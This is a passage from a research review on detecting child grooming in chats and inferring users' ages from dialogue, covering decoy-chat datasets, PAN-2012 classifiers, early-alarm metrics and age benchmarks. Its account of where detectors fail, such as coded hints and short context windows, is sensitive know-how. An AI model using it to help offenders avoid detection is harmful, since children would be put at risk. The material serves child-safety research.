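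A detector tuned on decoy chats would learn that a child's age usually comes up in plain words, but in about two thirds of the real cases the age difference was never stated plainly. Decoys may also supply too many of the weaker cues, because they brought up homework and family plans as excuses, which real victims rarely did. The archive is therefore a doubtful source for estimating how often a real minor mentions school, a rate of the kind used to calculate a likelihood ratio.

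Tudini and colleagues defend using decoy chats in their study. They argue that the offender's language is authentic whoever is replying, that the offender made every sexual turn they identified, and that decoys and children differ mainly later in the conversation. The first claim is the weakest, because how often offenders gave compliments and asked about sexual history varied with who was replying. The third is more persuasive, and it makes the position of the first sexual post more reliable than anything after it. Even so, a real victim's chat may seem to turn sexual abruptly only because the adult had already won the child's trust in person.

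A newer comparison shows that the type of chat also affects classifiers. In *A Fuzzy Evaluation of Sentence Encoders on Grooming Risk Classification*, Bihani and Rayz (2025) trained separate models on chats with victims, police and decoys to grade the risk in stretches of four messages. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models scored about 0.68 on victims' chats and 0.60 on decoys'. The gap was wider at the middle level of risk, at roughly 0.41 against 0.27. The decoy chats were harder to grade, which suggests they aren't simply cruder versions of real ones. Each model was trained and tested on the same kind of chat, so the scores don't show how well a model trained on decoy chats would work on chats with real children, which is what an operator would most want to know.

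### Who is missing, and why

Convicted offenders are a selected group even without the decoys. Perverted-Justice caught people who approached strangers in public chat rooms and usually set out to meet them. Black and colleagues distinguish these from offenders who are content to keep the contact online, whose behavior is arguably closer to what happens in a roleplay. The archive also excludes people who gave up early or never faced a court.

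The language is also old. Both the harmless and the grooming chats in PANC date from 2012 or earlier, and Vogt and colleagues note that the corpus contains no emoji. The chats are in English, so a detector built on them has no examples of how children write in Spanish or Korean. Even for American teenagers, words from that period would be poor age cues today.

Better data exist, but mostly in police files. Vogt and colleagues explain that in many countries, including Germany, it is a crime to obtain chat logs with sexual content involving children. The ban doesn't cover decoy chats because no child took part. The only earlier work Vogt and colleagues know of that used real grooming chats drew on messages from a children's online game, and its corpus isn't public. Ringenberg and colleagues obtained the chats of the 20 victims they studied from American law enforcement agencies after a full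 ethics review. Tudini and colleagues asked four Australian police forces and one state's courts only for chats with police decoys, and received none.

Access to the decoy material is uneven too. Perverted-Justice has closed its site, and the Forensic Linguistic Databank releases its copy only after a detailed application. Anyone can still download the cut-up version from PAN (2012), which helps explain why researchers keep using it even though it is badly suited to studying slow change.

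A detector could learn from private conversations without anyone collecting them in one place. *Enhancing Privacy in the Early Detection of Sexual Predators Through Federated Learning* (2025) explores training in which each participant's device or server improves a shared model locally and sends back only the changes to the model. Someone would still have to decide which conversations were grooming, and for real children's chats, that person would need the legal right to read them.

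## Experiments with grooming classifiers

Researchers first used these archives to train classifiers that assess finished chats, and some scored very well. But an operator needs to detect grooming while the conversation is still running, and a good score on finished chats is weak evidence that a classifier can do that.

### Judging finished chats

In the 2012 competition, 16 teams tried to find the offenders among about 219,000 users. PAN ranked them by an F-score, which combines precision and recall in one number:

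F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

With β = 1, the formula gives the F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally. PAN used β = 0.5 for finding offenders, favoring precision, and β = 3 for finding their most typical lines, favoring recall. A system with a precision of 90% and a recall of 50% would score 0.78 with β = 0.5 and 0.52 with β = 3.

The winning team, Escalante, Villatoro-Tello and three colleagues, scored 0.93 at finding offenders. *Sexual predator detection in chats with chained classifiers* (2013) describes their two-step method. One classifier picked out suspicious conversations, and a second decided which participant in each was the offender and which the target. Both used a bag of words, a list of the words in a text that ignores their order. Beforehand, the team discarded conversations that had a single participant, fewer than six messages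 per person, or long strings of unrecognized characters. This cut the test data from about 155,000 conversations to 15,000, but it also removed 32 of the 254 offenders, so the classifiers could not find them.

The same team scored 0.0002 at finding the offenders' lines, second to last among the 14 teams that tried. The best line score, 0.48, came from a team that placed seventh at finding offenders. A system can identify an offender quite reliably from everything they wrote and still fail to show which lines are harmful. That may be enough for an investigator, but an operator who wants to change a chatbot's next reply has to know when the story became harmful.

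The University of Antwerp's entry, *Conversation Level Constraints on Pedophile Detection in Chat Rooms*, combined a high-recall message classifier with a high-precision user classifier, then applied conversation-level constraints, which raised precision further. It ranked sixth at finding offenders, with a score of 0.81, and third at finding lines, with a score of 0.27.

Using more of a conversation didn't always improve these systems' results. Escalante and colleagues joined each user's messages into one text, cut it into thirds and trained a separate classifier on each third. The classifier for the first third reached an F1 of 73%, compared with 65% for one that used the whole text. Precision was above 93% in every case, so the difference came from recall, which was 59% for the first third and 50% for the whole text. The researchers suggest that offenders start conversations differently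 from other people, but that harmless chats can be just as sexual later on.

There are other possible explanations. The bag of words recorded only whether a word appeared, and a long text eventually contains words of every kind. PAN-2012 also stores its pieces of chat in no order, so the first third of a user's text may not be the real opening. Passing each classifier's prediction to the next as extra evidence produced a chain that did better than the single classifier for the whole text. More history seems to help a classifier that can track where in the conversation something happened.

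Escalante and colleagues also cite Bogdanova and colleagues, who found that standard word features separated grooming from general chat but not from sexual conversation between adults. Features that described behavior and emotion did better at the second distinction, which a roleplay operator needs far more than the first.

### Raising an alarm during the chat

In 2021, Vogt and colleagues turned the problem into one of early detection. Their system receives a chat one message at a time and decides after each message whether to raise an alarm. It never declares a running chat safe, since the next message could always change the verdict. It works as follows:

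1. A BERT model reads the latest 50 messages and labels this window as grooming or harmless. BERT is a language model from 2018 that interprets each word in the light of the words around it.
2. When a new message arrives, the window moves forward by one message and the model gives a fresh verdict.
3. The system counts the positive verdicts among the last ten windows and raises an alarm if there are enough of them. Vogt and colleagues call the threshold "skepticism" and set it at five.

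The count prevents a single odd window from triggering an alarm. It also partly makes up for a mismatch between training and use. BERT was trained on chat segments that begin after a long pause, often with a greeting, but the windows it classifies in use can begin anywhere. A higher threshold raised precision, lowered recall and delayed the alarms.

Neighboring windows share 49 of their 50 messages, so the last ten windows cover only 59 messages in total. The classifier works at the conversation level but uses only this short span at a time, so it is better suited to chats that turn sexual within a hundred messages than to roleplays that do so slowly.

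To score earliness and accuracy together, Vogt and colleagues used latency-weighted F1. Each correct alarm gets a penalty that depends on its warning latency l:

penalty(l) = −1 + 2 / (1 + e^(−p(l − 1)))

An alarm after the first message has a penalty of 0, and the penalty approaches 1 as the alarm comes later. The speed of the system is 1 minus the median penalty, and the final score is

latency-weighted F1 = F1 × speed

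The constant p determines how quickly the penalty for lateness grows. By convention, the penalty reaches 0.5 at the median chat length, but here that would be 1,055 messages, which Vogt and colleagues considered far too late. They instead chose p ≈ 0.0123, so that the penalty reaches 0.5 at message 90, by which point a typical labeled chat contains about 20 grooming messages.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Median latency | Speed | Latency-weighted F1 |
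|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 54 messages | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| BERT-base | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 18 messages | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| MobileBERT, for phones | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 44 messages | 0.72 | 0.58 |

The figures are averages over three training runs. One bad run accounts for much of BERT-large's low speed, so the smaller BERT-base may not be the better model.

A median latency of 18 messages is impressive, but the combined score of 0.81 needs careful interpretation because it multiplies an F1 measured on short chat excerpts by a speed measured on complete grooming chats. Vogt and colleagues say their models aren't ready for real use.

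The speed measure has two weaknesses. Because it uses the median, a system that caught 51 chats on the first message and 49 after two thousand messages would have a perfect speed of 1. It also counts from the start of the chat rather than the start of the trouble. An alarm at turn 160 of the airship story would come well before the first compliment, yet with this value of p its speed would be only about 0.25. For slow drift, counting from the turn where the drift begins would make more sense, but someone would have to label that turn.

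Vogt and colleagues also compared BERT with older methods on the 2012 data, giving each system only the beginning of a piece of chat. BERT's lead was largest when the systems had the least text. With the first 10% of the characters, BERT-large's F1 was as much as 8% higher than the previous best. The researchers believe the older methods, which treat words without their context, mostly caught chats with telltale words, while BERT could recognize innuendo.

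### Labels for single turns

Vogt and colleagues labeled every piece of a grooming chat as grooming, even pieces that contained only small talk. An and colleagues argue that a model trained this way learns to flag small talk. Their own system, SCoRL, learns from labels on individual turns. A turn is labeled risky if it involves a sexual topic or a move toward physical contact, and safe otherwise.

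The first stage of training taught RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, to detect whether the current turn was risky, given up to 50 turns of history. The second stage froze most of the model and trained only its final layers by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to collect more reward. After each turn, the program either continues the chat or stops it with an alarm.

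| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| Alarm on a risky turn | + speed |
| Alarm on any other turn | − speed |
| The chat continues | 0 |
| A harmless chat ends without an alarm | +1 |
| A grooming chat ends without an alarm | −1 |

Speed is 1 minus the penalty at that turn, so it starts at 1 and falls toward 0. An alarm at the start of a chat therefore raises the reward most if it is correct and lowers it most if it is wrong. The program does best to wait while the evidence is weak, then raise an alarm soon after the first clearly risky turn. An and colleagues added the full reward for waiting through a harmless chat after they found that smaller rewards made the program stop too readily.

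Replacing the reward scheme with a flat +1 for a correct alarm and −1 for a failure made the alarms come sooner, but precision dropped from 0.475 to 0.158. The main effect of "speed control" in the original scheme was to make the system wait longer before raising an alarm.

An and colleagues also changed the criterion for success, counting an alarm in a grooming chat as correct only if it comes on a risky turn. On 69 grooming chats and 11,733 harmless ones from PANC, SCoRL reached a latency-weighted F1 of 0.365, compared with 0.062 for Vogt and colleagues' BERT-base system. SCoRL's precision was higher (0.475 vs. 0.047) and its recall slightly lower (0.983 vs. 1.000).

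The published numbers are consistent only if an alarm on a safe turn of a grooming chat counts as a false alarm and not as a missed chat. On that reading, BERT-base's perfect recall means that it raised an alarm in all 69 grooming chats, but only about 15 of those alarms came on a risky turn. The counts below are approximate because they are calculated from the published rates.

| System | Harmless chats flagged, of 11,733 | Grooming chats flagged, of 69 | Of these, on a risky turn | Latency-weighted F1, by turn | Latency-weighted F1, by chat |
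|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 250 | 69 | 15 | 0.062 | 0.244 |
| RoBERTa with turn labels, first stage only | 40 | 69 | 22 | 0.211 | 0.489 |
| SCoRL, both stages | 56 | 68 | 59 | 0.365 | 0.401 |

The last column uses the older, chat-level measure, which counts any alarm in a grooming chat as correct. On this measure, the first-stage model beats SCoRL, 0.489 to 0.401. The first-stage model flagged fewer harmless chats, caught every grooming chat and raised its alarms a little sooner, so reinforcement learning improved only the placement of the alarms.

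The value of that improvement depends on what the alarm is for. A moderator who has to justify closing an account needs a message to point to, and SCoRL would supply one in 59 of 69 chats. An operator who only wants the chatbot to tone down the story might prefer the first-stage model. The turn-level measure would count it as a failure if a system recognized a predator's friendly opening and raised the alarm before the first sexual message. That is a strange way to grade early warning, though it guards against lucky guesses. Nearly half of BERT-base's alarms in grooming chats fell on turns with no strategy label, and 29% fell on exchanges of personal information.

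The turn labels improved performance more than the learning method did. When An and colleagues trained the first-stage model with every turn in a grooming chat marked as risky, its latency-weighted F1 was 0.002, compared with 0.211 when they used proper turn labels. But only 77 of the grooming chats in the training set had such labels, which the researchers consider too few to cover the ways a conversation can go. The labels also describe only the offender's strategy, not how the other person responds.

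BERT-base does so much worse here than in Vogt and colleagues' own test mainly because grooming makes up a much smaller share of the chats. Harmless examples outnumbered grooming by about 8 to 1 in their test and by 170 to 1 here. The implied false positive rate is between 2% and 3% in both, but chat-level precision falls from 0.82 to 0.215.

### How chat length distorts the scores

The grooming chats in An and colleagues' test data average 2,050 turns, and the harmless ones average 36. A system that can raise an alarm after any turn therefore has more than 50 times as many chances to flag a grooming chat as a harmless one, whatever it has learned about language.

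Imagine an alarm that ignores the text and goes off at random, with a chance of 0.1% at each turn. A rough calculation from the average lengths, which An and colleagues don't make themselves, gives

1 − 0.999^2050 ≈ 87% of grooming chats

1 − 0.999^36 ≈ 3.5% of harmless chats

An and colleagues also ran a smaller test with ten harmless chats for each grooming chat. On that test, the random alarm would have a recall of 87% and a precision of about 71%, even though it ignores the text. The true recall would be lower, because the 87% is based on the average chat length, which a few very long chats raise. Vogt and colleagues give a median length of 1,055 messages, at which the random alarm would go off in 65% of chats, enough to still look like a fairly good detector.

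Latency-weighted F1 would give a low score to a random alarm that succeeds because chats are long. Half of the alarm's successes would come after about turn 570, where the metric's speed factor is practically zero. Turn labels also guard against this problem, because an alarm counts only if it falls on a risky turn. SCoRL's 59 well-placed alarms are therefore hard to attribute to chat length. A study that reports only precision and recall for whole chats has neither safeguard.

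Vogt and colleagues cut the grooming chats into pieces to measure accuracy. This removes most of the difference in length between grooming and harmless chats, but their grooming pieces still average 64 messages and their harmless pieces 36, so a long piece is more likely to be grooming.

SCoRL flagged about 0.5% of the short harmless chats. If false alarms came at a steady rate per turn, SCoRL would flag about 5% of harmless 400-turn conversations, and BERT-base would flag about 21%. The steady rate is only an assumption. A long chat between friends might settle into a pattern that never triggers a false alarm, or it might grow more affectionate and trigger them constantly.

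Length can also be a genuine clue. Ali and Razi, in *Getting Meta*, studied young people's private Instagram conversations and found that metadata, such as conversation length, best predicted which ones were risky, while words and images were better for telling one kind of risk from another. Because all the conversations came from Instagram, length is less likely to stand in for the archive a chat came from. A platform can also measure length when encryption keeps it from reading the messages. Length would be a poor clue in roleplay, though, because devoted adult users write very long stories.

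### Messages compared with conversations

Most of these experiments compare one system with another and don't isolate the effect of reading more than one message. *Sliding into My DMs*, by Razi, Alsoubai and colleagues (2023), comes closer to doing so. They trained classifiers to detect sexual risk in young people's Instagram messages, some assessing whole conversations and others single messages. The best conversation classifier had an AUC of 0.88 and the best message classifier 0.85.

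AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The AUC is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random guessing would have an AUC of 0.5. In this study, the classifiers put such pairs in the wrong order 12% of the time for conversations and 15% of the time for messages.

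The small gap suggests that much of the sexual risk in these conversations was visible in individual messages, which favors per-message filters. It is much weaker evidence about gradual harm. The two classifiers ranked different things, and readers usually label a message harmful because they can point to something in it. Harm spread across many mild messages would therefore hardly appear among the message classifier's positive examples. The conversation classifier classified finished conversations, so its score doesn't show how early it could have flagged them. And because AUC averages over all thresholds, two classifiers with similar values can still differ a lot at the very low false positive rates that a large platform needs.

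A cleaner test gives the same model the same messages with and without the preceding ones. Cook, Zilka and colleagues (2023) did this with 24 Perverted-Justice chats in *Protecting Children from Online Exploitation*. Two researchers with a background in forensic psychology spent over 600 hours labeling each of the offenders' 6,771 messages for 11 strategies, such as building rapport, testing boundaries or managing the risk of discovery. The team then trained two versions of RoBERTa to judge whether a message supported a statement such as "This message is an example of control". One version read only the message, while the other also read the two preceding messages from each side.

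| Strategy | Recall from one message | Recall from five messages |
|---|---|---|
| Testing boundaries | 31% | 76% |
| Building rapport | 52% | 81% |
| Negotiation | 50% | 67% |
| Managing risk | 37% | 48% |

Precision changed little overall but fell from 70% to 65% for sexual topics. This pattern makes sense because a reader can usually recognize a sexual message by itself but needs to know what the other person has just said to recognize boundary testing.

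Five messages were still too few in some cases. Cook and colleagues noticed that some of the single-message model's errors involved offenders who kept asking the same question. The model treated each repetition as a new event, so it missed the pressure of repeated asking. In a long roleplay, such repetitions could be a hundred turns apart.

All 24 chats were grooming chats, so the experiment can't show how often either version would find "rapport" in harmless friendships, where it is common. Cook and colleagues also had an expert check the passages their software picked as examples of each strategy. Precision averaged about 94%, but the software found only 52% of the strategies present in a conversation when it offered its single best passage, and 63% when it offered three. The expert could reject bad examples but couldn't add ones the software hadn't shown. Cook and colleagues conclude that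 the technology can speed up research but isn't reliable enough to detect grooming in the real world.

### Inferring who is talking to whom

In *Enhanced Online Grooming detection employing Context Determination and Message-Level Analysis*, Street, Ihianle and colleagues (2025) build up from individual messages. They first determine whether an adult is talking to a child, and leave sexual language as separate evidence to add later. This is closer to what a roleplay operator needs, because it separates the participants' ages from the content.

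A classifier, such as BERT or RoBERTa, scores every message as adult-like or child-like. The system drops messages whose scores are too close to the middle. For each participant, it then calculates the probability of getting such an uneven split between adult-like and child-like messages by chance. If the probability is below a threshold, the system labels the person an adult or a child. Otherwise, it leaves the person unlabeled. A transcript with one adult and one child counts as an adult-child conversation.

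Suppose 15 of a user's 20 remaining messages look child-like. If each verdict were a fair coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so the system would label the user a child at a threshold of 5% but not at 1%. The operator can adjust the threshold to suit the consequences. Street and colleagues expect a stricter threshold to cause fewer false alarms but more misses. They prefer fewer misses at this stage because other evidence can still clear a conversation later.

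The coin-toss reasoning treats messages as independent, so a teacher who writes about school all evening could produce a very lopsided set. The training data are also a problem because the "children" in them were adult decoys. Street and colleagues left harmless chats out of this training because nobody knew which users in those chats were adults. They also point out that many conversations between adults and children are innocent, so the verdict is not enough on its own to show grooming.

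Only half of the method applies to a companion chatbot, because one side of the conversation is always the machine. That half predicts age from the user's own messages, and in roleplay it would need speaker binding first.

### Larger models and finer grades of risk

BERT can take in only 512 tokens at a time, so these systems work with short windows. The average complete grooming chat in PANC has about 9,300 words, which a current language model could read all at once. The scores of BERT and its relatives are therefore a poor guide to how well a detector could do today.

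Street and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins in which Llama, a family of models from Meta, reached a perfect accuracy of 1 at telling grooming from other chats. A perfect score on data like these may overstate how well a model detects grooming. The grooming and harmless chats in the standard 2012 collection come from different sites, so a capable model could succeed by recognizing the source. Perverted-Justice also kept its transcripts on an open website for years, so a model trained on large amounts of web text may have seen some of them before the test.

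*Evaluating Language Models on Grooming Risk Estimation Using Fuzzy Theory* (2025) argues against giving a whole chat a single yes-or-no label, which does little to help anyone step in before the harm is done. It proposes estimating the risk of each part of the conversation instead. Fuzzy theory lets categories overlap, so a passage can count as partly moderate and partly severe risk. This suits gradual harm, since a detector could track the risk as it rises.

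This approach also has trouble with hints. Bihani and Rayz graded risk in this way in their comparison of chats involving victims, police and decoys, and their models tended to miss passages where the offender used indirect or coded language. That qualifies Vogt and colleagues' hope that BERT-style models would catch innuendo. Such models may well do better than a list of sexual words but still miss hints, which are normal in a slow fictional courtship. However, Bihani and Rayz's models graded only four messages at a time, and a hint that is obscure in four messages can be obvious to someone who has read the previous two hundred.

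## Experiments in inferring a minor from dialogue

Street and colleagues' grooming detector first classifies participants as adults or children. Researchers had long been estimating writers' ages from text, a task called author profiling. They relied mainly on style and subject matter, such as vocabulary, grammar and favorite topics.

In 2006, Schler and colleagues sorted the writers of more than 71,000 blogs into three age groups and got about 75% right. The youngest group was aged 13 to 17 and the next 23 to 27, so the study left out 18- to 22-year-olds, who are the hardest to tell from a 17-year-old. PAN's *Author Profiling 2013* (2013) set a similar contest with authors in their teens, twenties and thirties, and the most accurate entry got about 65% right. The only age boundary an operator cares about is the eighteenth birthday, and *Aged to Perfection* (2025), a study of conversational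 English, found that a classifier's mistakes clustered at the boundaries between age groups.

Style also depends on the role a writer takes on. *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard*, for which thousands of players guessed the ages of Twitter users, argues that language reflects social identity, which may not match biological age. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six language models three handwritten exam answers about happiness, by writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old's answer was formal and guarded. Claude Fable 5 matched it to the right age in 33 of 36 trials, but DeepSeek V4 attributed it to an adult in 38 of 42. When the models had to estimate the age without a list of options, the best was right only a third of the time. Three texts that run against the stereotype can't show how common the error is, but a detector could similarly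 mistake a teenager who writes polished fantasy prose for an adult.

### From style to hints

Language models changed the method because they can use what a remark implies as well as how it sounds. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 read the comments of 520 Reddit users and guess eight personal attributes. In one example, the model named Melbourne based on a complaint about waiting to make a "hook turn", a maneuver drivers use there. Its first guess matched the labels the researchers had assigned by reading the profiles themselves 85.5% of the time overall and 78.3% of the time for age. In a simulation, they also had a chatbot steer conversations toward personal facts that the simulated users had been told not to reveal. The chatbot got the age right 49.6% of the time.

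Later work used self-reported ages. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 adults in four countries and removed messages that openly stated personal facts such as age. Llama 3.3, a model from 2024, then sorted the users into four age brackets. Its average F1 across the brackets was 0.51, barely above the 0.48 of a conventional classifier. When it settled on the right bracket, it typically needed 70% of the person's history. It correctly classified none of the 59 people aged 45 or over, partly because it treated interest in current technology as a sign of youth. The sample contained no minors, but the same error could make a detector mistake adults for teenagers.

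Models can also make the opposite error with children and overestimate their ages. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026) tested how well models estimate children's ages from transcripts of their speech. Google's Gemini gave an average age of 11.3 with 30 seconds of speech and 16.2 with six seconds. For the same reduction in speech, another model, Nemotron, went from an average of 14.9 to 22.4. Results may differ for typed messages, but the pattern suggests that a detector would be most likely to mistake a child for an adult early in a conversation, when it has little text.

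### A benchmark without stated ages

The most direct test of detecting minors from dialogue is the October 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, whose speaker-binding rules were discussed earlier. Their system predicts from a conversation alone whether the current speaker is under 18. For this task, they built 8,328 synthetic Chinese dialogues: 4,338 based on anonymized posts by people seeking emotional support, and 3,990 consisting of study questions based on 24 school textbooks and 15 adult courses or examinations.

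The adults are deliberately hard to distinguish from minors. Some are young people whose troubles sound adolescent, and others are university students or workers preparing for a professional exam. Words such as "exam" and "teacher" therefore appear in the dialogue of both adults and minors.

All the training dialogues openly state the speaker's age or stage of life, but none of the 1,665 test dialogues do, so a system that only learned to spot statements like "I'm in eighth grade" would find none in the test. The test dialogues also use different scenarios.

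This separation guards against a known weakness of synthetic data. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) used artificial conversations to train probes, simple classifiers that predict a user's age group and other attributes from a chat model's internal activity. The probes scored 0.94 to 0.98. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) later reached 0.91 to 0.98 on the same kind of data by counting words and short strings of letters, so the wording alone was enough to predict these attributes.

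In Zhang and colleagues' test, a Chinese version of RoBERTa trained on the explicit dialogues reached an F1 of only 0.654 on the implicit ones, which suggests that most verbal shortcuts from the explicit dialogues did not work there. The implicit dialogues could still contain their own telltale wording. Training a word-count classifier on some of them and testing it on the rest would be a good way to check, but their baselines don't include this.

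### Deciding whether to infer age at all

Guessing a person's age from indirect remarks intrudes on their privacy, and most conversations give no reason to do it. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a separate trigger to decide whether to run the age classifier. The trigger should fire when a request concerns the speaker's likely age, school stage or risks connected with being a minor, but not for a general question about education or a passing mention of a nephew. Several weak signals that agree may justify the check, though a single school-related word may not be enough.

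On 192 test requests, the trigger fired on 86% of those that called for it, up from 72% before its written instructions were automatically revised, while precision stayed at about 82%. The results for the age classifier don't include the requests that the trigger missed. If the trigger's misses and the classifier's misses were independent, a trigger with 86% recall followed by a classifier with 90% recall would find about 78% of minors. This estimate is rough because the two tests used different data. A roleplay operator could avoid the trigger's misses by running the classifier on every user, but would then be profiling every adult on the platform.

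### Whose test is it?

Suppose a user asks a study assistant to explain ionic bonding before Thursday's Year 9 chemistry test, which pupils take at 13 or 14. Over the next 20 turns, the user mentions a detention and a phone the school confiscated. A parent, a teacher or a pupil could use these same school words.

| Mentioned in the dialogue | If a parent is typing | If a teacher is typing | If a pupil is typing |
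|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday's test | A son is taking it | The user wrote it | The user is taking it |
| The detention | The son has to attend | The user is supervising | The user has to attend |
| The phone | It belongs to the son | The user took it from a pupil | It belongs to the user |

A classifier that counts school words would score the three users alike. Zhang and colleagues' system uses speaker binding to tell them apart. All three cues belong to the son in the parent's version and describe the user's job in the teacher's version.

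Every cue that counts as direct evidence also needs a short verbatim or near-verbatim quotation from the current dialogue. For the pupil, this might be a remark about having to sit the test. The model must record its own summaries and guesses in separate fields, so that it can't later treat "seems to be in Year 9" as something the user wrote. It also sorts the evidence into the user's aims, self-descriptions, activities and timetable. The system retrieves up to three similar training dialogues for comparison, but resemblance to a child's conversation isn't enough to establish that this user is a child.

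The user's own schoolwork is strong evidence that they are a minor, and a lasting adult responsibility is strong evidence that they are not. Tone, emotion and family quarrels are weak evidence, and count only when several fit together and nothing stronger contradicts them. If the parent sounded sulky and complained about a nagging mother, those cues might suggest a teenager, but a remark about getting home from a night shift to help the son revise would outweigh them.

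The user might also ask about ionic bonding, mention the test and leave. Any of the three people could have written that, so the system would return its negative label and treat a pupil as an adult. Zhang and colleagues note that a deployed system could ask for clarification or apply a cautious policy instead. *SaplingGuard* (2026), a guardrail for teenagers' conversations with chatbots, marks unsupported attributes as "unknown", which at least separates a lack of evidence from evidence of adulthood.

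SaplingGuard stores each lasting attribute, including age, with a confidence score and replaces the stored value only when a new estimate has a higher score. This prevents the profile from changing with every message, but an overconfident early mistake could persist for hundreds of turns. For five of the six models in Lee's experiment, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher when the model was wrong.

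*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, used GPT-4o-mini with a simpler rule to select Reddit posts that teenagers had probably written. The rule required one direct statement of age, one very strong clue plus a moderate one, or three moderate clues. Slang and an emotional tone were never enough. The rule is easy to inspect, but it doesn't check whether three moderate clues all reflect a single fact. The researchers did not verify the writers' ages, so the rule's accuracy is unknown.

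### How well the system did

Zhang and colleagues used the same small 2025 model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in both their full system and a version that relied on a direct prompt. The figures are averages over three runs, and the last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Minors missed, of 833 | Adults flagged, of 832 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 0.832 | 0.882 | 0.856 | 98 | 149 |
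| Full system | 0.936 | 0.904 | 0.920 | 80 | 52 |
| Full system before revision | 0.901 | 0.893 | 0.897 | 89 | 82 |
| Without similar cases and other context | 0.867 | 0.923 | 0.894 | 64 | 118 |
| Without the quotation requirement | 0.943 | 0.861 | 0.900 | 116 | 43 |

The full system found slightly more minors than the direct prompt, but its main advantage was wrongly flagging only about a third as many adults. Half the speakers in the test were minors, so precision would be lower on a platform where few users are minors.

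Part of the improvement came from revising the system. A second model analyzed the system's errors on validation dialogues and proposed 25 changes to its instructions and other resources. Eleven passed a fixed set of checks, which ruled out any change that lowered F1. The original structure had already raised F1 from 0.856 to 0.897, and the revisions raised it to 0.920.

Removing the similar cases and the information about timing and scenario more than doubled the number of adults flagged. This context seems to help the model recognize adults who sound young. Zhang and colleagues removed all of it at once, so the result doesn't show which part helped.

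Without the requirement to quote evidence, the system missed 36 more minors and flagged slightly fewer adults. The requirement therefore made the system more likely to flag someone as a minor, even though it forbids conclusions without evidence. Having to find quotations may make the model search the whole dialogue and notice small cues it would otherwise miss.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of speaker binding, because the direct prompt also told the model to consider whom each cue was about. The model still flagged 149 adults, so the instruction alone is not enough for a model of this size, but we can't tell from this experiment how much worse the results would be without it. A current large model might do far better with a direct prompt, which would make the extra machinery less useful.

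### Where people also struggle

To see how hard the task is for people, Zhang and colleagues gave 40 test dialogues to 50 adults aged 20 to 30 with no special training. They deliberately included many difficult dialogues.

| Type of dialogue | Number | Readers' average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 | 83.4% |
| Adversarial | 10 | 80.8% |
| Hard | 15 | 65.7% |
| Boundary | 5 | 54.8% |
| All | 40 | 72.6% |

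On boundary cases, the readers did little better than chance. Any two readers agreed on about 70% of the dialogues. Unlike most of Lee's models, the readers were somewhat more accurate when they were more confident. They were right 55% of the time when least confident and 79% when most confident.

The system scored 60%, 77.5% and 65% on these dialogues in its three runs, so it beat the average reader only once. These scores are well below its 92% accuracy on the full test set. Its answers were also much less stable than on the full set, where its scores barely changed between runs. An operator could run the check several times and treat disagreement as a sign of doubt, though a model can make the same mistake every time.

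Combining the readers' votes worked better than relying on one person. Readers reached a majority on 38 dialogues, and the majority was right on 33 of them (87%). They split evenly on the other two, and in both the speaker was meant to be a minor. The majority's accuracy suggests that many of the hard dialogues contain usable evidence that individual readers miss. For the two evenly split dialogues, however, the correct answer comes from how the researchers built them, and the text alone may not show whether the speaker is a minor.

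### What roleplay adds

In a roleplay, people other than the user may have written some of the age cues. Kieserman and colleagues found Character.AI greetings that assign the user a role, such as a high school student paired with a classmate for a project. The character's creator wrote that detail, and the user may be an adult who liked the premise. Many creators also put several characters into one chatbot, such as a family or classroom, so a detector can't assume that each side of the chat is one person.

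Teenage characters are common beyond the most popular chatbots. In a random sample of 1,000 characters that Kieserman and colleagues examined, 157 had a stated age, and 28% of those included someone aged 13 to 17. Adults play teenagers, and teenagers play pilots, doctors and married couples. A detector that mistook the character's age for the user's would produce these results:

| | Character is a teenager | Character is an adult |
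|---|---|---|
| User is a minor | Correct flag, wrong reason | Missed minor |
| User is an adult | False alarm | Correct pass, wrong reason |

A detector that classified users by their character's age could score well in a careless test. If 80% of users played characters who were minors or adults like themselves, it would be 80% accurate without using any evidence about the user.

The rule that puts strong cues first could make matters worse. Suppose a 13-year-old plays a captain with a crew to pay and a daughter at boarding school. If the detector attributes these lasting adult responsibilities to the user, they would outweigh the user's real remark about a phone curfew. An adult playing a pupil would face the opposite problem, because the character's homework would look like the user's own.

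The most useful evidence probably comes when the user steps out of the story, as when the airship player leaves for double science. Users do this on roleplay platforms. In *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on Character.AI, a 14-year-old described using characters sometimes for roleplay and sometimes for venting.

*We Are What We Remember* (Jia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system for companion chatbots with separate entries for the real user, the user's fictional avatar and the chatbot's character. The lesson and the phone rule would go under the user, and the captain's crew under the avatar. Each entry links to the dialogue it came from, which would also supply the quotations that Zhang and colleagues require. Jia and colleagues tested whether the memory improved the chatbot's recall and replies, but not whether it could help tell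 minors from adults.

No published experiment appears to measure how accurately a system can infer a user's age during roleplay. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark contains no roleplay, and they acknowledge that it doesn't establish performance on real platforms. A fair test would need users of known age, all four combinations of adult or minor user with adult or minor character, and stories long enough for cues about both to build up. It would also need to report accuracy separately for each combination, because an overall score could hide the fact that a detector relied only on the character sheet.

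## Detecting sexualized drift in chatbot roleplay

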